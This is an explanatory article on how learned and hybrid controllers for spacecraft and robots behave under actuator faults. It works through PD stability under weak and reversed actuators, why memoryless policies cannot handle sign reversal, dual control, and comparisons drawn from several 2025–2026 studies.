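# Learned controllers under actuator faults: end-to-end policies compared with hybrid designs that limit what is learned

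## What are actuator faults, and how do end-to-end and hybrid controllers differ?

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns a command into force or motion, such as the motor in a robot's joint, a thruster on a spacecraft or the rudder of a ship. A controller is the rule that computes the commands, many times a second, from measurements of the machine's motion. Engineers usually design it on the assumption that the actuator delivers roughly the force commanded. In an actuator fault, that assumption no longer holds. A motor may weaken, jam or push backwards, for example, while the controller may keep issuing commands suited to a healthy machine.

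Engineers traditionally derived controllers from equations of physics. Many controllers now contain neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a computer tunes on data. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers that apply one family of such methods to spacecraft alone. A network may do the whole job of turning measurements into commands, or only a small part of it.

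### The feedback loop

Suppose a spacecraft has to turn about one axis to a target angle. Its actuator is a reaction wheel, a flywheel on an electric motor. When the motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the spacecraft's body turns in the other.

Sensors measure the state, which here means the current angle and the turning rate. The controller compares the state with the target and computes a command, a torque (turning force) in newton-metres. The wheel converts the command into a real torque, and physics does the rest:

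inertia × change in turning rate per second = applied torque + disturbances

Then the sensors measure again and the loop repeats. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for any machine. The next state depends on the present state, the input and a disturbance, and a "feedback controller" or "policy" maps the state and the target to the input. The paper treats the two terms as synonyms, though in the learning literature "policy" mostly means a trained network.

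Most of the trouble with actuator faults arises because the controller in this loop measures motion but not the torque that the wheel actually applied.

### What can go wrong with an actuator

A short formula covers most faults:

applied torque = g × commanded torque + b

The gain g, also called effectiveness, is 1 for a healthy wheel and 0 for a dead one. The bias b is a torque that appears regardless of the command.

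*Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (Yue, Shen and colleagues, 2019) explains why some faults multiply the command and others add to it. Damage to the motor itself (failed winding insulation, a partly demagnetised magnet, worn bearings) changes the coefficients of the motor's equations. Over one short time step h, this damage multiplies the command, to a first approximation, by e^(Δa·h), where Δa is the shift in the coefficient. Faults in the drive electronics, such as a lost switch in the inverter that powers the motor, add an offset to the command.

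Because an exponential is never negative, wear alone cannot make a wheel run backwards in this derivation. A reversal must have another cause, such as the wiring or the software. Yue and colleagues therefore restrict the gain g to values from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues' three-axis fault model uses the same range, as does the model in *Fault-tolerant control of nonlinear systems* (Masti, Grande and colleagues, 2026). A proof that a controller tolerates every fault in such a model does not cover negative gains.

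The faults that matter for the comparison of controllers are these:

- Partial loss of effectiveness means a g between 0 and 1. At 0.6, in the example of Masti and colleagues, the actuator works at 60% of its nominal value. Worn bearings can do this to a wheel, and marine growth to the propulsion of an underwater vehicle.
- A gain increase means a g above 1, so that the wheel overdelivers. A badly calibrated motor drive would have this effect, as would a thruster that receives propellant at a higher pressure than its calibration assumed.
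- Sign reversal means a negative g. At −1 the wheel produces full torque in the wrong direction. Crossed motor leads or a wrong sign in a configuration file are enough. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare it to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way: trying harder does not help, because each correction now adds to the error.
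- A stuck actuator gives the same output whatever the command, so g is 0 and b is some constant. A thruster valve that jams open does this, and so does a rudder that jams at an angle.
- A pure bias leaves g at 1 and adds a constant b. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) keeps the two effects apart in its tests on simulated robots: scaling factors between 0.4 and 0.9 in one set of trials, constant offsets in another.
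- Delay means the right torque at the wrong time. No choice of g and b can express it, because the applied torque now depends on an earlier command. *Resilient Trajectory Tracking to Partial Loss of Control Authority over Actuators* traces it to the reaction times of sensors and thrusters.
- Swapped channels need more than one axis. The command for the roll wheel reaches the pitch wheel and the other way round, perhaps because a technician crossed two connectors.

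With three axes, g becomes a three-by-three matrix. For a healthy spacecraft, this matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A weak wheel lowers one diagonal entry, a reversal makes one negative, and a swap moves two of the 1s off the diagonal.

Yue and colleagues class saturation, the limit on how much torque a wheel can produce, as a constraint rather than a fault, since healthy wheels have it too. But it interacts with faults. They note that most reaction wheels produce less than 1 newton-metre at best, and a wheel that has lost half its effectiveness can produce only half its normal maximum torque.

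No controller can compensate for certain actuator losses. If the only wheel on an axis fails, for example, no command can turn the spacecraft about that axis. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (Riano-Rios, Nehma and Tiwari, 2025) notes that designers therefore often fit more than three wheels. Theorists often assume that enough actuators still work. *Observer-Based Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Tracking Using Sequential Lyapunov Analyses* (2020), for instance, requires that the surviving thrusters can still produce three independent torques. Comparing controllers is informative only when the faulty machine can still be steered.

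### Ways to compute a command

The proportional-derivative (PD) controller is the standard simple choice:

command = Kp × (target − angle) − Kd × turning rate

The Kp term pulls the spacecraft towards the target like a spring, and the Kd term slows it so that it doesn't swing past. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) simulates a spacecraft that has, on one axis, an inertia of 1 kg·m², a Kp of 22.5 and a Kd of 12. Suppose it sits at rest two degrees (0.035 radians) from its target. The formula gives a command of about 0.79 newton-metres. A wheel fault doesn't change the formula, but it does change the torque applied. A wheel with a gain of 0.5 applies 0.39, and a reversed wheel applies 0.79 away from the target. If an otherwise healthy wheel has a constant bias of 0.1, the spacecraft comes to rest about a quarter of a degree off target,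 where the Kp term cancels the bias.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the machine to predict its motion. At each step, a solver searches for the sequence of torques over, say, the next ten seconds that brings the spacecraft to its target with the lowest penalty, which might combine squared pointing error with a small term for effort. The solver can enforce explicit limits, such as the wheel's maximum torque and a maximum turning rate. The controller applies only the first torque in the sequence, then measures the state and solves the problem again. The predictions are only as accurate as the model, and an ordinary model fixes the gain at 1.

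Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the hand-written rule with one learned by trial and error. The designer specifies a reward, such as a penalty for pointing error and torque, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of a policy network to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. In Lu and colleagues' formulation, the network receives the errors in angle and turning rate and outputs a torque. RL needs almost no knowledge of the physics but a great deal of experience, so training mostly happens in a simulator. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees of stability or safety for RL that learns without a model. After training, the weights commonly stay fixed.

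Domain randomization can prepare such a policy for machines that differ from the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) applied it to actuator failure in a simulated four-legged robot. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one leg at random and multiplies its actuator's output by a random coefficient k. One baseline draws k uniformly from 0 to 1.5. This range, the training envelope, covers dead, weak and overstrong actuators but not reversed ones. Training maximises the reward averaged over all values of k, so it produces one policy that does well on average across the envelope rather than a separate response to each fault.

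### From fully analytic to fully learned

Hybrid controllers fall between analytic controllers, which have no trained component, and end-to-end learned controllers, which are almost entirely trained. Lu and colleagues write several hybrids as short input-output formulas, such as command = baseline command + learned term for a residual design. The table shows which part of each design is learned in the turning-spacecraft example.

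| Design | What the learned part outputs | What sets the torque command |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed analytic | Nothing | The PD formula or the MPC solver |
| Adaptive analytic | Nothing; a derived equation updates an estimate of the wheel's health | A control law that uses the estimate |
| Learned fault estimate with a formula | The wheel's present gain, or only its sign | The PD command divided by the estimated gain |
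| RL-assisted MPC | Settings for the solver, or its first guess | The solver |
| Hierarchical | An intermediate target angle | The PD formula |
| Residual correction | An extra torque | The PD command plus the extra torque |
| Learned fault estimate with a learned policy | The estimate and the torque | The policy network |
| Filtered or monitored policy | A proposed torque | The policy network, unless a separate check overrides it |
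| End-to-end | The torque | The policy network |

Arguments about learning should include adaptive analytic designs, which they tend to leave out. For example, Riano-Rios and colleagues put an uncertain "health matrix" for the wheels into the spacecraft's equations of motion. Their controller handles attitude tracking and wheel-fault detection together, and it adapts without a neural network in the loop they describe.

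Dividing the command by g beforehand, as in the third row, cancels the fault if the estimate of g is right and there is no bias. For pure reversals, this means flipping signs. *BAPR* (2026) writes the fault as a matrix of +1s and −1s and multiplies the command by the same matrix, so the two flips cancel. The underlying policy is also trained, but it stays frozen while the formula corrects for the fault.

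Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) trains a network to infer hidden physical conditions from recent history and pass the estimate to a controller. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) uses RMA to infer actuator faults on a simulated spacecraft, with a runtime shield that can put the craft into a safe holding mode. The study also tests a fixed PD controller, an end-to-end policy and classical adaptive controllers, making it one of the more direct comparisons available.

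### Two meanings of "narrow"

Engineers who want some of the benefit of learning without letting a learned controller run the whole machine often propose keeping the learned part narrow. "Narrow" can refer to two different restrictions.

Hybrid designs can limit the learned part's role or its authority. If its role is limited, the learned part performs one task, such as estimating a wheel's gain, and analytic code does everything else. If its authority is limited, it can change the command only by a bounded amount, such as 0.1 newton-metres in either direction.

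A learned component can have a narrow role but large authority over the command, or the reverse. An estimator that outputs only the sign of the gain has about the smallest role possible, but its authority is total because one wrong bit reverses the entire command. A bounded residual term can respond to anything in its input and serve any purpose that training gave it, but it can never change the torque by much. Residual designs don't include this bound by default. The formula in Lu and colleagues has none, so the designer has to add one.

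### Learned, or blind to the fault?

Controllers also differ in whether they receive information about the fault, which is a separate matter from how much of the controller is learned. Lu and colleagues distinguish policies that receive only the state or its history from policies that also receive an estimate of the actuator's lost effectiveness and bias. Masti and colleagues draw the same distinction in analytic control. Passive fault tolerance uses one fixed control law that must handle every fault on a list, while active fault tolerance detects the fault, estimates its severity, and then changes the law. They warn that the time needed to make this estimate can itself lead to instability.

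Identifying the fault requires comparing a command with the motion that follows, because a single reading of angle and rate does not contain enough information. In the example above, a command of 0.79 newton-metres to a healthy wheel changes the turning rate by about 0.9 degrees per second within 0.02 seconds, the simulation's time step. If the gyroscope records half that change, the gain may be 0.5, or it may be 1 with a bias of −0.39. One measurement cannot determine both unknowns, so telling these cases apart takes a second, different command. A PD controller does not compare commands with motion, and neither does an end-to-end policy that receives only the current state. A policy that receives a history of commands and motion could in principle learn to do so.

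If an end-to-end policy loses control after a fault, learning is not necessarily the cause. A fixed PD controller has no learned parts and also has no information about the fault. A fair test would run controllers of both kinds on the same faults, with and without fault information. Similarly, Lu and colleagues stress that a hybrid's reported performance belongs to the complete system, and that measuring the learned part's contribution requires an ablation (a rerun with one component removed).

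The question is which of these designs keep working after an actuator fault, and whether that depends on how much of the controller is learned, what the controller can infer about the fault, or how much the learned part can change the command.

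## Why is a reversed actuator different in kind from a weak one?

A wheel at half strength has a gain g of 0.5, and a wheel that runs backwards has a gain of −1. As g falls towards zero, a spacecraft under a sensible control law turns more slowly or begins to swing, but it still reaches the target, whereas a negative g makes the same law drive the spacecraft away.

### The PD controller on a weak, dead and reversed wheel

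Take a spacecraft with an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a target angle of zero, so that the angle is also the error. The PD gains here are 1 and 2, which keeps the arithmetic simple:

u = −angle − 2 × rate

The wheel applies g·u. Writing angle″ for the angular acceleration, the motion follows angle″ = g·u, or

angle″ + 2g × rate + g × angle = 0

The solutions are built from terms of the form e^(st), where s is a root of the characteristic equation s² + 2gs + g = 0. The error dies out only if both roots have negative real parts. For this quadratic, that happens exactly when both coefficients, 2g and g, are positive.

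For positive g, the damping ratio is √g. A ratio of 1 gives the quickest return without overshoot, and lower ratios mean more swinging.

| Gain g | Roots | Behaviour from rest, off target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (twice) | Returns without overshoot |
| 0.25 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | Damping ratio 0.5: overshoots by 16%, settles about four times more slowly |
| 0 | 0 (twice) | Stays where it is |
| −0.01 | 0.11 and −0.09 | Error eventually doubles about every 6 seconds |
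| −1 | 2.41 and −0.41 | Error eventually doubles about every 0.3 seconds |

The product of the two roots is g, so any negative gain, however small, gives one positive root and makes this spacecraft unstable. At g = −1, an error of 2 degrees grows to 4.4 degrees after one second and 37 degrees after two. A real wheel would soon reach its torque limit, and the craft would then keep accelerating the wrong way with the wheel at that limit.

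Tighter control makes this worse. With the stiffer gains from the earlier example, 22.5 and 12, a reversed wheel gives a root of 13.6, so the error doubles every twentieth of a second.

Not knowing the size of g is a much smaller problem than not knowing its sign. Suppose a machine's error x grows by itself at a rate a·x, and the controller applies u = −k·x. The total rate of change is then (a − g·k)·x, so if g is positive, any k above a/g makes the error shrink. An engineer who knows only that g is positive can let k rise for as long as the error persists. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey of such methods, describes a rule of this kind that stabilises every first-order linear system with positive g, while k settles at a finite value. If g is negative, raising k makes the error grow faster, and the same rule responds by raising k further.

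Knowing the sign of the actuator's effect also helps Masti and colleagues. Their single fixed control law has to work for every effectiveness from 0 to 1, but it never has to give opposite responses to the same error.

### No fixed rule without memory works for both signs

A memoryless controller computes its command from the current state alone. The PD formula does this, and so does a neural network that receives only the current angle and rate.

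Consider again a machine whose error x grows by itself, so that the rate of change of x is a·x + g·u with a > 0, and let the controller be any function u = f(x). To shrink a positive error, f(x) must be below −a·x on a healthy machine (g = 1) and above a·x on a reversed one (g = −1). No number satisfies both conditions, so for at least one sign of g the error does not shrink at x, and a machine that starts there can never get closer to zero.

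The argument for the spacecraft is slightly different, because the craft only drifts when left alone. When it is at rest at a positive angle, the command cannot be zero, or the craft would stay off target forever. If the controller is a continuous function, meaning that small changes in the state make small changes in the command, then the command for a craft at rest must have the same sign at every positive angle. If that sign is negative, as with PD, a reversed wheel accelerates the craft away from the target. To return, the craft would first have to stop, but whenever it stops at a positive angle, the wheel pushes it outward again. If the sign is positive, the same thing happens with a healthy wheel.

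The proof applies whether an engineer derived f or an algorithm trained it, since networks made of the usual layers are continuous functions. More training data or a larger network can't get around it. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues found that a different limit affected both reinforcement learning and a conventional robust design. They balanced a simulated stick on a cart and varied the height of the one point on the stick that the controller could see, which changes the best performance any controller can reach.

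The proof assumes that the rule stays fixed over time. Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, points out that a rule that changes over time can succeed in a related problem, where the controller can measure the size of an error but not its sign. Alternating the direction of the push at every step removes the error within two steps if there are no disturbances. The same method works for reversed actuators, and the controller needs only a clock, not a memory of past measurements. If next x = x + g·u, pushing with u = x at one step and u = −x at the next works for either sign of g, because one of the two pushes must be in the right direction.

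A more practical version is to shake the actuator continuously. Lu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction*, add a fast oscillation to the command and vary it with a measure of the error. The oscillation changes the error in proportion to g, and the actuator then multiplies the resulting correction by g again. The average effect therefore depends on g², which is positive whatever the sign of g. They present the method as an alternative to Nussbaum's adaptive law, which was the first solution to the unknown-sign problem but can overshoot repeatedly if its first guess is wrong. The actuator has to move constantly, and the guarantee holds only if the oscillation is fast enough.

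### Linear memory is not enough

A fixed linear controller cannot handle both actuator signs on the spacecraft, even if it has memory, such as an integral term that accumulates past error or a filter that smooths measurements.

Linear systems reduce to polynomials in s, where s stands for differentiation. Write the machine as g·N(s)/D(s) and the controller as −Y(s)/X(s). The roots of D are the machine's poles, its natural rates of growth or decay. With the loop closed, stability depends on the roots of

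D(s)·X(s) + g·N(s)·Y(s)

All of the roots must have negative real parts. In a physical machine, the response fades at high frequencies, so D·X has a higher degree than the term containing g, and the polynomial's leading coefficient doesn't depend on g. We can therefore scale that coefficient to 1. A stable polynomial with a positive leading coefficient is positive at every real s ≥ 0, because it is positive for large s and has no roots in that range.

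If the machine has a real pole p that is zero or positive, then D(p) is zero and the polynomial's value at p is g·N(p)·Y(p). Changing g from 1 to −1 flips the sign of this value. Stability requires a positive value, so at least one of the two loops is unstable. For the spacecraft, D is s² and p is 0, and with the PD controller the value is g.

Rantzer (2020) states in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* that no linear feedback stabilises the same kind of machine, a double integrator (acceleration proportional to command), if the sign of the input is unknown.

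The proof requires a real pole, but a machine whose only instability is a growing oscillation has complex unstable poles. *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems* describes the classical test for whether one linear controller can stabilise two systems. The test counts only real unstable poles and zeros, so such a machine passes it, and in principle a single fixed linear controller can stabilise the machine with either actuator sign.

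### What training on both signs does to a policy

If no memoryless policy can handle both signs, what does training on both produce? A one-step example gives most of the answer. Let next x = x + g·u, and choose u to minimise the expected squared error after the step:

E[(x + g·u)²] = x² + 2·x·u·E[g] + u²·E[g²]

The minimum is at u = −x·E[g]/E[g²].

- If g is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, E[g] is 1 and E[g²] is 1.25, so the best command is −0.8x. The weak actuator leaves 0.6x and the strong one −0.2x. Both errors shrink.
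- If g is 1 or −1 with equal probability, E[g] is 0 and the best command is zero. The policy does nothing.

Okamoto and colleagues drew training gains uniformly from 0 to 1.5. E[g] and E[g²] are then both 0.75, so the best command in this calculation is the full correction, −x, and no gain in the range makes the error grow. Widening the training range usually makes a controller more robust but reduces its performance somewhat. Extending this range to run from −1.5 to 1.5, however, reduces the best command to zero, so the controller makes no correction at all.

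Making reversals rare in training doesn't solve this. If one machine in ten is reversed, the best one-step command is again −0.8x. At each step, that command cuts a healthy machine's error to a fifth of its previous value but multiplies a reversed machine's error by 1.8. Training over longer episodes gives more weight to this growth, so it favours a weaker correction. For a rule of the form u = −k·x that minimises the expected squared error after ten steps, the best k is about 0.06. This controller is nearly useless on the healthy machines, which still have 55% of their initial error after ten steps, and the reversed machine's error still grows by 75%.

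Benad and colleagues prove a more general version for policies that see only the state. Running a policy on a reversed machine is equivalent to running its mirror image, which negates every command, on a healthy one. If the scores of a policy and its mirror image on a healthy machine can never add up to more than some total, then no state-only policy can average more than half that total when normal and reversed actuation are equally likely in training. The assumption is reasonable for tasks such as reaching a target, where pushing the opposite way undoes progress, and the low scores of state-only policies on their Actuator Inversion Benchmark fit it. Benad and colleagues note that the result does not rule out higher scores for policies that receive a history.

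In their terms, a family of conditions is "overlapping" if a single state-only policy can come close to the best performance in every one of them, and "non-overlapping" if every such policy must do substantially worse than the best in at least one. Moderate changes in actuator strength usually produce overlapping conditions, but reversals do not, because a normal actuator and a reversed one need opposite commands, and the midpoint between those commands is zero.

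### Finding the sign requires a push

The controller can detect the reversal by solving the one-step equation for g. Suppose x is 1, the controller applies u = −1, and the next x is 2. Then g is −1, so the next command, u = +2, brings the error to zero. The controller needed only one command and its effect to find g, but it had to remember both, and the error doubled before it fell.

Rantzer (2026) explains in *Minimax optimal dual control* that a controller can observe how a machine moves by itself without using the actuator, but must use the actuator to observe its effect. The engineer A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for control that requires "probing as well as directing", as Rantzer writes in the slides *Dual Control Revisited*.

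The push must be large enough to stand out from sensor noise and disturbances. If these add a random error with standard deviation σ and g is either 1 or −1, a push of size σ gives the wrong sign 16% of the time. The error rate falls to about 2% for a push of 2σ and about 1 in 700 for a push of 3σ. Nine pushes of size σ are as reliable as one of 3σ if the errors are independent and the controller averages all nine results. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, so the controller still needs a second, different command.

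A controller that holds the error near zero issues small commands, and small commands carry little information about the actuator. The averaged policy above is the extreme case. It applies zero when the sign is unknown, so it never generates the data needed to identify the sign. A PD controller generates that data without being designed to. After a reversal, its error and commands grow, and a record of them would soon reveal the fault, but the PD formula keeps no such record. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computes the dual control law for almost exactly the one-step machine used here. It compares that law with cautious control, which shrinks its commands when the gain is uncertain, and with certainty equivalence, which treats the current best estimate as exact.

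Rantzer's 2020 controller needs little memory to detect a reversed actuator. At each step it takes the part of the motion that the machine's own dynamics don't explain, multiplies it by the motion the command should have produced, and adds the result to a running sum. It uses the normal control law when the sum is positive or zero, and reverses every command when the sum is negative. In a simulation of a double integrator, it at first moves the actuator more than a controller given the correct sign in advance, and then settles.

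Even with this rule, not knowing the sign weakens the performance guarantee. Rantzer's analysis measures performance as a total of squared errors and commands, with an allowance for disturbances. For a machine at rest one unit from its target, the matrices in the example give a guaranteed bound on this total of about 6 if the sign is known and about 75 if it is not. Old data can also slow adaptation. When Rantzer flipped the sign partway through a simulation, the controller took longer to adapt than at the start, because data from before the flip still counted in the controller's sum. Forgetting old data would speed up adaptation but leave less data to average out the noise. Flips during operation matter most for faults, and *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that Nussbaum's method can also perform poorly when the sign changes over time.

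The 2026 controller handles unknown strength as well as unknown sign, and it probes at random. With enough data, it applies the usual correction. With no data, its command averages zero, as in the averaging calculation, but is typically as large as a full correction. An even chance of a full push in either direction would fit this description. Unlike the averaged policy, this controller learns from its commands.

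If the machine is unstable and the actuator has a limit, a wrong guess about the actuator's sign can make recovery impossible. Suppose next x = 1.2x + g·u, where g is either 1 or −1 and the command u cannot exceed 1 in either direction. Even when the sign is known, the controller can only correct errors smaller than 5, because larger errors grow faster than the actuator can reduce them. At x = 4, a full push the wrong way gives 5.8, which is past that limit. A test push of 0.1 gives 4.9 at worst, which is still recoverable, provided the sensors can detect the effect of such a small push. The test push must be large enough to detect above the noise but small enough to keep the error below 5, and waiting narrows that range because the error keeps growing.

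### When a machine survives a reversal

These arguments concern machines that need active control to reach or hold their target. A machine that is stable by itself can tolerate reversed feedback, as long as the feedback is weaker than the machine's own tendency to return. If the error x changes at the rate −x without control and the controller adds u = −k·x, a full reversal gives a total rate of (k − 1)·x. The error still dies out for any k below 1, only more slowly. A ship that rights itself after a wave could survive a reversed roll stabiliser if the stabiliser is weak enough. Doing nothing is also safe for such a machine, so the zero command that averaging produces would be unhelpful but not dangerous. There is also less reason to probe. In dual-control calculations for a process with two possible gains, the optimal law does no probing if the process is stable enough, and it probes over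 a wider range of conditions as the process becomes more unstable.

A reversed actuator can also look like a weak one when several actuators share an axis. If three equal wheels share the torque and one runs backwards, the total gain is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. The PD controller then has a damping ratio of 0.58 and the spacecraft settles, much as it would with a single weak wheel. With two equal wheels, the reversed wheel cancels the other and the total gain is zero, even though both motors work. A controller that could identify the reversed wheel would regain full torque by flipping the sign of that wheel's command.

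A fault can contain a reversal even when every wheel delivers full torque with the correct sign. If the roll and pitch channels are swapped, for example, each axis receives the command meant for the other. This makes no difference when the roll and pitch errors are equal, but when they are equal in size and opposite in sign, each axis receives the negative of the command it needs. For that combination of errors the gain is −1, and the PD controller diverges at the same rate as with a reversed wheel.

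## What happens to end-to-end learned controllers when an actuator fails?

End-to-end policies have failed badly in tests with faulty actuators, for different reasons. In some cases training never produced a working controller, and in others the policy worked until it encountered a condition not included in its training. A policy without memory also cannot detect that its actuator has changed, which alone can cause it to fail if the actuator's effect has reversed.

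### The AMPLE-GNC comparison

Shojaei tested several controllers with faulty actuators in Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, in six degrees of freedom (three of position and three of rotation). The main controller belongs to AMPLE-GNC, a guidance, navigation and control system that also includes a small language model for turning instructions into plans. The tests covered sign faults, which reverse an actuator, and continuous-gain faults, which change its strength.

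The AMPLE-GNC controller uses Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) to infer the fault from recent history. It recovered from 97.8% of sign faults and 94.4% of continuous-gain faults inside its training envelope. The strongest classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of continuous-gain faults. An end-to-end policy trained from scratch with reinforcement learning scored 0%, as did a PD controller with no fault information.

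Outside the envelope, a retrained version of the RMA-based controller scored between 57% and 67%. Adding four times as much data from the original range made it worse. Shojaei concludes that generalization depends on the breadth of the randomization, not the volume of data. The result supports the claim about volume, but testing the claim about breadth would require training on the same amount of data from a wider range, and the abstract gives no score for such a run.

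The abstract also omits the number of trials. Even 20 trials per controller would be enough to separate 0% from 97.8%, the main contrast, but the middling scores would be less certain. For example, 12 successes in 20 trials, or 60%, are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%.

A bigger gap is that the abstract does not define a recovery, which makes the PD score hard to interpret. A reversed wheel makes PD unstable, so 0% on sign faults is what the theory predicts. But on a wheel that is merely weak, PD still brings the single-axis spacecraft to its target, only more slowly. The abstract does not specify whether PD's 0% covers both kinds of fault. If it does, there are a few possible explanations:

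- The continuous-gain faults include negative gains.
- The definition of recovery is strict, with a short deadline or a tight pointing tolerance. Some of the failures could then be spacecraft that were still on their way to the target when time ran out.
- Something else in the simulation, such as a torque limit, defeats PD.

It is also unclear how much of the winning controller is learned. The RMA estimator is a trained network, but the component that turns its estimate into a torque could be either a trained policy or a formula. Either way, the highest-scoring controller has a learned part, so the comparison does not show that learned controllers in general fail under actuator faults.

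### How to read the end-to-end policy's 0%

Four facts about the end-to-end policy would change what its score means, and the abstract gives none of them.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the policy control a healthy spacecraft? | The faults caused the failure | The score contains no information about faults |
| Did it receive past commands and the motion that followed? | It had the evidence it needed, but training did not teach it to use it | It could not have identified a reversal |
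| Did it train on the same faults as the RMA-based controller? | The faults were not new to it | The test took it outside its training envelope |
| Did it get as much training? | The gap reflects the design or the training method | More training might close some of the gap |

The 0% result would count most strongly against end-to-end learning if all four answers were yes. It would then suggest that a single network trained only on reward struggles to learn fault inference and control together, even with all the necessary information. If the policy had no memory, 0% on reversals would be unsurprising however long it trained, provided it could control the healthy spacecraft. A comparison of training budgets must also include the simulated experience used to train both RMA's estimator and its controller.

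The PD controller has no learned parts and failed just as completely, which is evidence against blaming learning alone. If the end-to-end policy had no memory, a more plausible shared cause is that neither controller could detect that the actuator had changed. But the two may have failed for different reasons, since a sensibly tuned PD controller works on a healthy spacecraft and the end-to-end policy may never have done so.

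### Training that never produced a working controller

A learned controller can fail on a fault that was present throughout its training. *Predictive and Learning-Based Control of Underactuated Satellite Attitude Dynamics* (Lacedonio, 2026) simulates a satellite that has permanently lost two of its four reaction wheels. It still has the other two and magnetorquers, coils that produce torque by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Lacedonio first designed a model predictive controller (MPC) for the damaged satellite, then trained a network to copy its commands (imitation learning).

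The network's 14 inputs gave the satellite's current attitude error, turning rates, wheel momenta and local magnetic field. It had three hidden layers of 128 units each and output three torques and three magnetic commands. Training minimised the mean squared difference between these outputs and the expert's.

The network trained on data from the same damaged satellite configuration it later had to control. The damage never changed, so the network did not need to detect it. Even so, Lacedonio judged its behaviour in the feedback loop too poor for it to replace the model-based controllers. This judgement is qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than a success rate. But PD and MPC both remained serious candidates for the same satellite, so the loss of the wheels alone does not explain the network's failure.

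A controller trained to imitate an expert can be unstable even when its commands closely match the expert's. Suppose the error x becomes 1.2x + u at each step, where u is the command. The expert applies u = −0.25x, so the error shrinks by 5% per step. A copy that has learned u = −0.19x makes the error grow by 1% per step. At x = 0.1 the two commands differ by only 0.006, which adds very little to the mean squared error but is enough to make the loop unstable. Lacedonio also warns that a copied controller may generalise poorly to states that are rare in the expert's data. The copy's own mistakes can take the satellite into those states.

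Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy inside the feedback loop, so training directly penalises an error that grows slowly. RL can learn hard control tasks from scratch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer a simulated spacecraft through the atmosphere. Under normal conditions, their best algorithm earned more reward than an industry-standard controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, Tammam (2025) trained a policy to approach another satellite from up to 25 metres away. Across 100 fault-free trials, it finished an average of 4.9 centimetres from its goal.

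But adding faults can make training harder. Fabisch and colleagues wanted their policies to cope with flaps that respond slowly, but the full range of flap speeds produced some training tasks that were much harder than the rest, so they trained on a narrower range and tested on the full one. Tammam gives a similar reason for widening the range of conditions gradually: too much variety at the start can prevent a policy from learning stable behaviour. For this reason, an end-to-end policy that had to learn to fly and to handle every fault at once could score 0%, even though the same network might have learned to control the healthy spacecraft.

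### Conditions outside the training envelope

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) isolated the effect of the training simulation unusually well by training two policies to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The policies had the same network design, learning algorithm and reward, but one trained in a detailed simulation of the laboratory equipment and the other in a simplified linear version that left out friction in the cart and hinge. Each policy trained until it could balance the simulated pendulum for about 20 seconds.

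Both policies worked in simulation. The policy from the simplified model also balanced the pendulum in the detailed simulation, although the cart strayed slightly past its limit of 0.2 metres from the centre. On the real equipment, this policy failed in three of five runs. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook back and forth the whole time. The policy from the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

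Xu and Tran then started the detailed simulation from 80,979 states. The policy from the detailed model stabilised 57% of them, and the policy from the simplified model stabilised 20%. They had concentrated the samples around states that earlier runs had shown to be recoverable, so the difference between the percentages is more informative than either one alone. A sensitivity analysis identified the missing cart friction as a likely main cause of the difference.

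Friction changes how far the cart moves for a given motor voltage, much as a mild actuator fault would, although no actuator broke in this experiment. Both policies were entirely learned and had no memory. One succeeded and the other failed because they were trained on different models.

The re-entry study's results are more mixed, as its policies handled one kind of change better than the conventional controller did and others worse. The simulated vehicle descends from an altitude of 93 to 10 kilometres and slows from 7,378 metres per second to about 150. Two flaps control pitch and roll, and thrusters control yaw. The conventional controller is a PID controller (PD plus a term that accumulates past error) whose gains vary with speed and air pressure.

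Fabisch and colleagues first trained policies with a fixed starting attitude, mass, mass distribution and flap speed, then changed these conditions one at a time:

- When they shifted the starting attitude by between 1 and 10 degrees, the pure RL policies were considerably less stable than PID.
- When they altered the mass distribution, PID was again more robust, most clearly when they rotated the distribution about the vehicle's vertical axis.
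- When they slowed the flaps, the pure RL policies were consistently more robust than PID.

The flap test is the closest of these to an actuator fault. Flap bandwidth, which measures how quickly a flap follows its command, is normally 30 radians per second, a response time of very roughly 1/30 of a second. At 12 radians per second, the response takes about 1/12 of a second, longer than the 1/14 of a second between the controller's commands. PID's performance dropped sharply below 14 radians per second. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the learned policies held up because RL adds random variation to the commands during training, which may have incidentally prepared them for flaps that don't follow commands exactly.

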